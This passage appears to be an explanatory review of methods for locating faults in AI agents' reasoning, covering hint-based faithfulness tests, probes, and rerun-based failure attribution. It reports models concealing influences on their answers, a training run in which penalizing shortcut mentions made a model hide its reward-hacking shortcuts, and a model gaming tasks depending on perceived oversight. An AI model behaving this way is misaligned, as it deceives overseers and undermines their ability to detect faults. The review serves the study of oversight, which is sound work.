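importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

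In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup". This sentence had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences look like routine self-checks, but the second led the model to find a sign error.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in their main test qualified. They asked language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. Noise in the measurements limited how well any model could do, but even the best fell far below that limit. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

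Models that the researchers trained for the job did much better, but mainly on reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. This is encouraging, since people mostly look for faults when a result is wrong. However, the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to identify and explains little. Human readers also lack the large set of measured examples that the trained models learned from.

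### Does the text mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

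Suppose a model switches its answer to match a hint on 40 out of 100 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. Its faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

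| What the hint claimed | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it through unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The first row is the most worrying for agents, because an agent's input usually includes much of its own earlier writing. If an agent gets a date wrong in an early step, it may rely on that date in a later step without mentioning it. Young tested multiple-choice questions, not agents, so this is only a guess.

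The higher rates are not good evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. For the hint about the professor, one method gave 54% and another, which accepted certain key phrases alone, gave 97%. Reasoning text can mention the professor's opinion without making clear that the answer depended on it.

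The test also counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. But adding almost any text to a question can change a model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance.

Anyone who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but they may have answered briefly because the prompt told them to select exactly one option. Either way, the reasoning text is worth reading when looking for a fault, if the product shows it.

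Even reasoning that mentions a hint may have played no part in the decision. Du and colleagues gave a small model stories in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote anything, so its reasoning made little difference.

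### How training can hide a fault

During training, a model may get a high score by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If developers try to discourage shortcuts by penalizing reasoning that mentions them, they can make the model's written reasoning less informative.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

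*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number also rose by 26%:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
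| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

Shortcuts had become more common and the hidden ones had quadrupled, but a developer who counted only the mentions would think that shortcuts had become slightly rarer.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it to produce any released model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned its shortcuts stayed about the same. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the size of the effect could be quite different in another run. At the end of the run with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for finding them.

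Less obvious training choices may also affect faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered its faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without making it less accurate.

A model's design may also make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what drove its decision. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* warns that the technique can make reasoning text less faithful, although this is reportedly not a problem with Astra at present.

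### Why the text is still worth reading

A model often needs to write out its reasoning to do a task, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. If the person gets the product wrong, the mistake is probably on the page. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Agents' tasks often require written reasoning because the agent has to keep track of what has changed.

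*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with agents that had to decide whether to move log files, some of which were locked. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. With reasoning that matched the history, an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. With reasoning written for an unlocked file, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The agent mostly followed the reasoning text even when the history contradicted it.

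In another version, the history first stated whether the file was locked and later reported that this had changed, much as the ticket buyer changed her date. One of the two models tested moved the file this many times:

| Reasoning the agent had | File now locked | File now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 |

The agent tended to act on the original statement and miss the change when it had no reasoning, but usually got this right when it had its own reasoning. The second model moved a locked file 98 times without reasoning and 7 times with it, although with reasoning it also moved few unlocked files (12).

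If the ticket agent's reasoning contains the wrong date, that date may well have led to the wrong purchase, but the reader still has to check the model's input to find out how the date got into the reasoning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared 45,000 responses with and without them. The hints influenced the responses, but the models didn't acknowledge this. So the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is probably a better guide to what drove its decision than the explanation it gives afterwards.

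Some faults are visible in an agent's written reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated, but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. A reader can catch such a fault by checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. But it can be difficult to tell what an agent has concluded. The measured rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers used a simple program to extract the decision from free text or had the agent label it explicitly.

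Du and colleagues' results on math problems also suggest that many wrong answers develop while the model is writing. With extended reasoning turned off, the models were likely to give their eventual wrong answer from the first step in only 1% to 3% of cases. With it turned on, this happened in 12% of cases for the one model tested. But that model's probability of giving the wrong answer usually rose gradually (59% of cases), and a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24%. So a reader may find where the reasoning began to go wrong but no single sentence that caused the error.

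### Looking inside the model

When an agent's written reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it processes text. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to read one piece of information from these numbers, such as which answer the model is currently most likely to give. A probe on the ticket agent might show that June 5 was already the most likely answer before the agent had written anything about dates, in which case its written reasons came after the choice.

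Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely a model was to give each answer after every step of its reasoning. The model typically settled on an answer well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step, and the remaining steps didn't change that answer's probability. Probes could identify from the model's activations which stage of this process it had reached. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled on an answer shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

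This could save people a lot of work when they look for a fault, because a mistake made after the answer has settled probably didn't cause it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that was asked which of five runners had the greatest average speed. After the first step, the probability of its final answer was already 97%. The model then took ten more steps to calculate the runners' speeds, all correctly, but the probability hardly changed, so checking that arithmetic would not show how the model had reached its answer.

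The same paper comes close to locating a fault inside a model. When the researchers removed one pattern from the activations of a fairly small model, its answer to a logic question changed from wrong to right. They conclude that the pattern had caused the model to settle on the wrong answer. Reading the text could not have established this. But this is one example from a question-answering test, not an agent's run, and it doesn't explain why the model learned the pattern or when the pattern would cause another error.

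Finding information in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model used it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid, and found that they could act badly even when the information they needed was still present in the model. Editing the reasoning text strongly changed which actions the agents favored, much more than editing an internal pattern that predicted how decisive they would be. If a probe found June 12 in the ticket agent's activations, that would suggest the correction had reached the model, but it wouldn't explain why the model failed to act on it. Searching the input would be a much easier way to check whether the correction had reached the model.

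These methods require access to the model's activations and the skill to interpret them. Developers running an open model can get that access, and so can the companies that train closed models, but people using a closed model through an app or website can't. A ticket buyer or caregiver would need a tool that turned the measurements into something readable, such as a mark in the text where the answer settled.

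People can learn something about what caused a decision by changing the model's circumstances, without looking inside it. *Why do models task game* examines why models sometimes satisfy the letter of a task without doing what the user wanted. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended on what the model took to be true about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. The ticket buyer could try a crude version of this test by starting a new conversation, giving only the corrected date, and checking which date the agent selects before it pays.

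## Is the step people point to really the cause?

In many studies, the researchers knew where the fault was because they had planted it. When an agent fails naturally, they usually ask experts or language models to read the trace and mark the step where the run went wrong, and treat that answer as correct. Recent experiments have tested such answers by rerunning agents from the middle of failed runs. Most of the marked steps were not where the agent's chance of success fell. But a step can be a mistake without lowering that chance, so the disagreement is partly about what to count as the cause.

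### How often annotators agree

If two people read the same trace and mark different steps, at most one of them has found the step they were asked for. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured this in a pilot study. Six annotators read 18 solutions to hard physics problems, which language models had written in numbered steps. The annotators had nine worked examples and a training video to learn from. They looked for the first false step, and this is how often two of them agreed:

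| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first false one | 43.4% |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% |

The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. The researchers eventually decided to count a dropped approach as an error only if the model stated something false while trying it.

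Some studies of agents' runs report higher agreement, even though the runs are often much longer than these solutions. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each marked the step responsible for the failure in 110 coding runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time, but this figure covers only the 86 runs in which at least two annotators marked the same step. Including the other 24 runs, where no two annotators agreed, lowers the agreement to 52% (0.667 × 86/110). The figures also imply that all three annotators agreed on only 43 of the 110 runs.

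Leaving out the ambiguous runs makes sense for building a set of clear test cases. But agreement on the remaining runs doesn't show how often people could find the responsible step in an unfiltered set of failed runs.

The annotators in this study also saw which steps three language models had marked. One of them, GPT-5.4, had marked the same step as the final human label in 55.8% of the coding runs. When GPT-5.4 had to find the step from the trace alone, it matched the label in only 10.5%. Qi and colleagues point out that the models had details of the failed tests when they made their suggestions, but not when they worked from the trace alone. This may explain most of the difference, but some annotators may also have accepted suggestions they wouldn't have thought of themselves. To measure this anchoring effect, the researchers would have needed a group of annotators who worked without suggestions.

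The same concern applies to Traverse, a large collection of labeled runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built from coding, computer-use and science tasks. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

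If chance alone would produce 5% agreement, a kappa of 0.73 means that the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. That is much better agreement than in the physics pilot. But for at least some of the runs, the annotation screen showed suggestions from language models, and two people who see the same suggestion may agree because of it. The researchers told annotators to check every step themselves, which may have reduced this effect.

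Experts are often unsure of their own answers too. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that several later studies have used. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling it. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labeled step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, and each attempt could have gone wrong at a different step.

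### Four definitions of the decisive step

Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone read the traces perfectly, because studies define the step they are looking for in different ways:

- **The first mistake.** Rahman and colleagues look for the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. Yeadon and colleagues also label the first false step. They deliberately don't ask which step was most responsible for the answer, because they expect people to judge that less reliably.
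- **The earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run.** This is the definition in Who&When, which Qi and colleagues also adopt.
- **The step at which success became impossible.** Chen and colleagues use a version of this for the 220 failed runs described earlier.
- **The step with the largest fall in the chance of success.** Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this by restarting the agent many times from different points in the same run.

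The last definition needs some notation. Let h_t be everything that has happened up to and including step t. Then V(h_t) is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there, with however many steps it has left. The drop at step t is

drop at t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

To estimate V(h_t), researchers repeatedly restore the agent's files and messages to their state after step t, let the agent continue, and count the successes. If 9 of 20 reruns succeed, the estimate is 45%.

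Suppose the theater-ticket agent fails in five steps. The user asked for June 5 and then changed the date to June 12. The agent starts with a 60% chance of success.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent notes the wrong price but never uses it | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | A summary of the conversation keeps both dates but not which came last | 45% | 15 points |
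| 3 | The agent concludes that the user wants June 5 | 10% | 35 points |
| 4 | The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for June 5 | 0% | 10 points |
| 5 | The agent reports that the booking is complete | 0% | 0 |

The first mistake is at step 1. The earliest correction that would have rescued the run is at step 2, where a better summary would have led the agent to June 12. The largest drop is at step 3, and success becomes impossible at step 4. Four careful annotators could therefore each mark a different step and be right by their own definitions.

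The drops add up to the 60 points the agent had at the start, so each step's share of the loss can serve as its share of the responsibility. Step 3 accounts for 35 of the 60 points, or 58%. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and "erosion" if the loss is more spread out.

Harmless first mistakes are common. In the main study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 107 solutions that contained an error still reached the right answer. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not labeled as responsible for the failure.

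In one annotated example, an airline agent was helping a customer who wanted to change a booking and had $200 to spend. At step 9, the agent ignored the hours the customer wanted to fly but still found a suitable flight. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline required the same class for the whole booking. From step 33, it kept trying different ways to pay for this impossible change. The payment failures are the easiest part of the trace to notice, but the annotators marked step 25.

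The Who&When definition by Zhang and colleagues also assumes that once a step is corrected, the later actions will be correct too. Taken literally, this would make step 1 of the ticket run decisive, because correcting the price and then doing everything else properly would also produce the right ticket. Annotators presumably don't read the definition so literally, but they have to imagine how the agent would have continued. Shen and colleagues instead let the actual agent continue, including any further mistakes it makes.

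### Where the chance of success actually fell

Shen and colleagues tested a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They had it attempt each of 150 software repairs eight times, then studied 47 failed runs on tasks it sometimes completed. They used an average of 331 reruns for each failure, 15,576 in total.

Four language models from OpenAI read the same 47 runs and marked the first mistake in each, using the instructions from Traverse. Researchers call models in this role judges. A human annotator with a background in software engineering labeled 30 of the failed runs without knowing how any of them had ended. Their answers fell as follows:

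| Position of the answer | Four AI judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, but before success had become very unlikely | 45 | 8 |
| After success had become very unlikely | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |
| Total | 188 | 30 |

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step, defined here as the one where the chance of success dropped most. The researchers also measured the chance of success just before and just after the steps the judges had marked. For 66% of the judges' labels (107 of 162), it didn't fall. They had the same measurements for ten of the human's labels, and five showed no drop.

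The human usually marked a step that came too late. Of the 23 labels, 18 came after the largest drop in rerun success. In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing problem in a plotting library. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 reruns from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the problem must be in another part and searched for that part instead, and none of the 32 reruns from there succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed, and the human marked step 20. Nobody chose step 6, probably because a search command looks harmless in a trace.

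This is good evidence that the step a reader marks is often not the one where the agent lost its chance of succeeding. The exact percentages are less reliable.

The rerun results are also noisy. Simulations by Shen and colleagues suggest that their full procedure identifies the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore have disagreed with the measurements in most runs, though not nearly as often as these judges did. The researchers typically used 16 reruns on each side of a marked step, which makes small drops hard to detect. If the true chance of success fell from 45% to 35%, the reruns would show no drop about a third of the time.

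Many failures had no single step that caused them. Thirty of the 47 were erosion, and Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of their failed runs. If a person has to name one step in a run like this, the answer will be somewhat arbitrary.

The study is also narrow. It had only one human annotator, all four judges came from the same company, and every task was a software repair. Judges did about as badly on the failures of a second, weaker agent, but that agent came from the same model family. The researchers could not reproduce about a quarter of the runs they had selected, sometimes because a program printed random values. Agents had a limit of 100 steps, so part of a late drop may come from agents running out of steps.

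The judges' labels were still better than random. The steps chosen by the two best judges, together with the steps immediately before and after, accounted for 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% for a random step. But the labels weren't good enough for deciding when to restart a failing task. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the point identified from their measurements would raise the agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label would lower it by three to eight percentage points. The labels did badly partly because the two newest judges also marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs, so the agent would have abandoned work that was going well. The comparison favors the measurements, because obtaining them requires rerunning the agent many times.

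### Testing a suspicion by changing the step

A person who suspects a step can test it with far less work by changing that step and letting the agent continue. Ma and colleagues automated this in DoVer, which builds on the editing tool AGDebugger. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and names a suspect step in each attempt. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step, and DoVer runs the agents from there three times.

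Ma and colleagues applied this to 234 attempts by Magentic-One, the team of five agents described earlier:

| Verdict on the suspicion | What happened in the three reruns | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least two succeeded | 49 |
| Partly confirmed | Fewer succeeded, but at least two followed the change and made clear progress | 16 |
| Refuted | At least two followed the change but made little or no progress | 46 |
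| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

In one refuted case, the language model had blamed the web agent for failing to find a data file. The change told the agent to open the file, which it had already done. It opened the file again, and the run still failed.

Over half of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the change. For example, the system told the web agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for this and improved how it read PDF files, DoVer rescued three runs whose tests had been inconclusive.

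A confirmed suspicion may also be wrong, because some reruns would succeed without any change. If each rerun had a 30% chance of doing so, at least two out of three would succeed 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), and DoVer would count the suspicion as confirmed. The paper's main comparisons don't include reruns from the same step without the change, so it's hard to tell how many of the 49 confirmations happened this way.

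Even a change that clearly helps may not show where the fault began. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each make the same failed run succeed. In the ticket example, a better summary at step 2 would work, but so would a reminder just before step 4 that the date is June 12. The reminder would show that the run could still succeed at that point and that the agent lacked or had overlooked the date, but not that the fault was in the purchase.

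*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a failed run except the last. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them would turn the failure into a success. CausalFlow found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps qualified as responsible, so the method is selective.

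For the web-search and medical-browsing tasks, however, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded, rather than rerunning the task. They checked 30 repairs from each set by hand and judged 91% and 86% correct, respectively. They also gave the model that proposed corrections the right answer to each task and told it not to use the answer directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on web search and six on medical browsing, so some of the corrections probably worked because they contained a hint. A correction that works because of a hint doesn't show that the original step was wrong.

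*DeFA* (2026) skips the reruns. It uses a language model to predict, for each suspect step, whether a better action was possible and whether it would have made the run succeed. This takes much less compute, but the prediction is untested, like a human annotator's.

### How accurate automated attribution is

Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually score a program by how often it picks the step that a person labeled. Scores have improved since 2025, but in most of the tests below, programs missed the labeled step at least half the time.

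On Who&When, the best method Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 named the right step in 14.2% of runs and the right agent in 53.5%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts several times in a run. Naming the agent is therefore easier, because a program can pick the right agent but the wrong step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for the step and 72.3% for the agent, among the higher figures so far. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28% to 31% for a system that first turns the trace into a structured graph, compared with 2% to 4% for a language model that reads the whole trace at once.

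| Study | Failed runs | Best accuracy on the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Teams of agents | 14% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Coding | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Computer use | 32% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Science, about 12 steps per run | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues | Teams of agents and a coding agent, with reruns | 33% |
| Qi and colleagues | Average of seven sets of runs | 34% |
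| Qi and colleagues | The longest of those sets, about 120 steps per run | 24% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Teams of agents | 50% |

These figures come from different runs and use different definitions, so they don't show which program is best. Many of the models are also several generations old. A near miss can still help a person looking for a fault. In the coding runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 22% of the time but came within three steps 49% of the time.

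Uncertain labels partly explain the low scores. GPT-5 matched 53% of the 15 Who&When labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain, and 7% of the 14 they considered uncertain. A program can't reliably match labels that experts dispute. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for this by accepting any of the listed steps when a run's labels include more than one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes learning from failed runs without step labels, which it describes as costly and often ambiguous.

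A judge's belief about the outcome can also change where it sees a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language models sound physics solutions and a wrong answer labeled as correct. The models reported an error in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. The experiment didn't include people, but annotators who know that a run failed may likewise find fault with a step they would otherwise have accepted.

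### A mistake and a drop in success are different things

One could reply to Shen and colleagues that their judges did what they were asked, which was to find the earliest error. But the study scored the answers by where the chance of success fell. These two points can differ in three ways without anyone being mistaken.

A reasonable decision can cause an agent to fail. Suppose two files could contain a bug and the evidence favors the wrong one. An agent that opens that file first has made no error, but it may keep following the false lead. In 81% of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues identified, the agent was only reading or searching. A judge who follows the Traverse instructions counts only "state-changing" thoughts and actions as errors, and so may pass over many of these steps.

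A real error can also leave the outcome unchanged, either because the agent later corrects it or because the run was already going to fail. It may still matter to someone who relies on the agent. The wrong price in the ticket example did no harm, but in another run the agent might use such a price to decide whether a seat is within the buyer's budget. Khanna and colleagues define a fault as erroneous reasoning, so the error is a fault in both cases.

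The third limitation of the reruns is the most serious. They compare each step with what the agent usually does, so they can't detect a mistake it always makes. Suppose the ticket agent overlooks every change of date in a long conversation. Its chance of success falls to nearly zero as soon as the buyer changes the date, so the reruns show no drop when it picks the wrong date. Shen and colleagues had to leave out tasks like this. Of their 150 tasks, 36 were completed at most once in eight attempts, and only 21 had results mixed enough to study. Reruns are best at finding where an agent went wrong on a task it can do. A user who wants to know when to override the agent probably cares more about the mistakes it makes every time.

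First-mistake labels can be useful even when they don't mark the cause. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labeled runs and used it to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on a set of computer-use tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among finished attempts requires recognizing bad work, which is possible without knowing exactly when it went wrong.

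To find out whether a consistent mistake causes a failure, someone has to change what the agent does or sees and compare the results with those from unchanged runs. A developer who suspects the ticket agent's summaries could run the agent ten times with the original summary and ten times with a corrected one that gives only June 12. If the agent buys the right ticket once with the original summary and nine times with the corrected one, the summary is very likely a cause of the failure. If it still buys the wrong ticket with the corrected summary, the developer should look for a fault later in the run.
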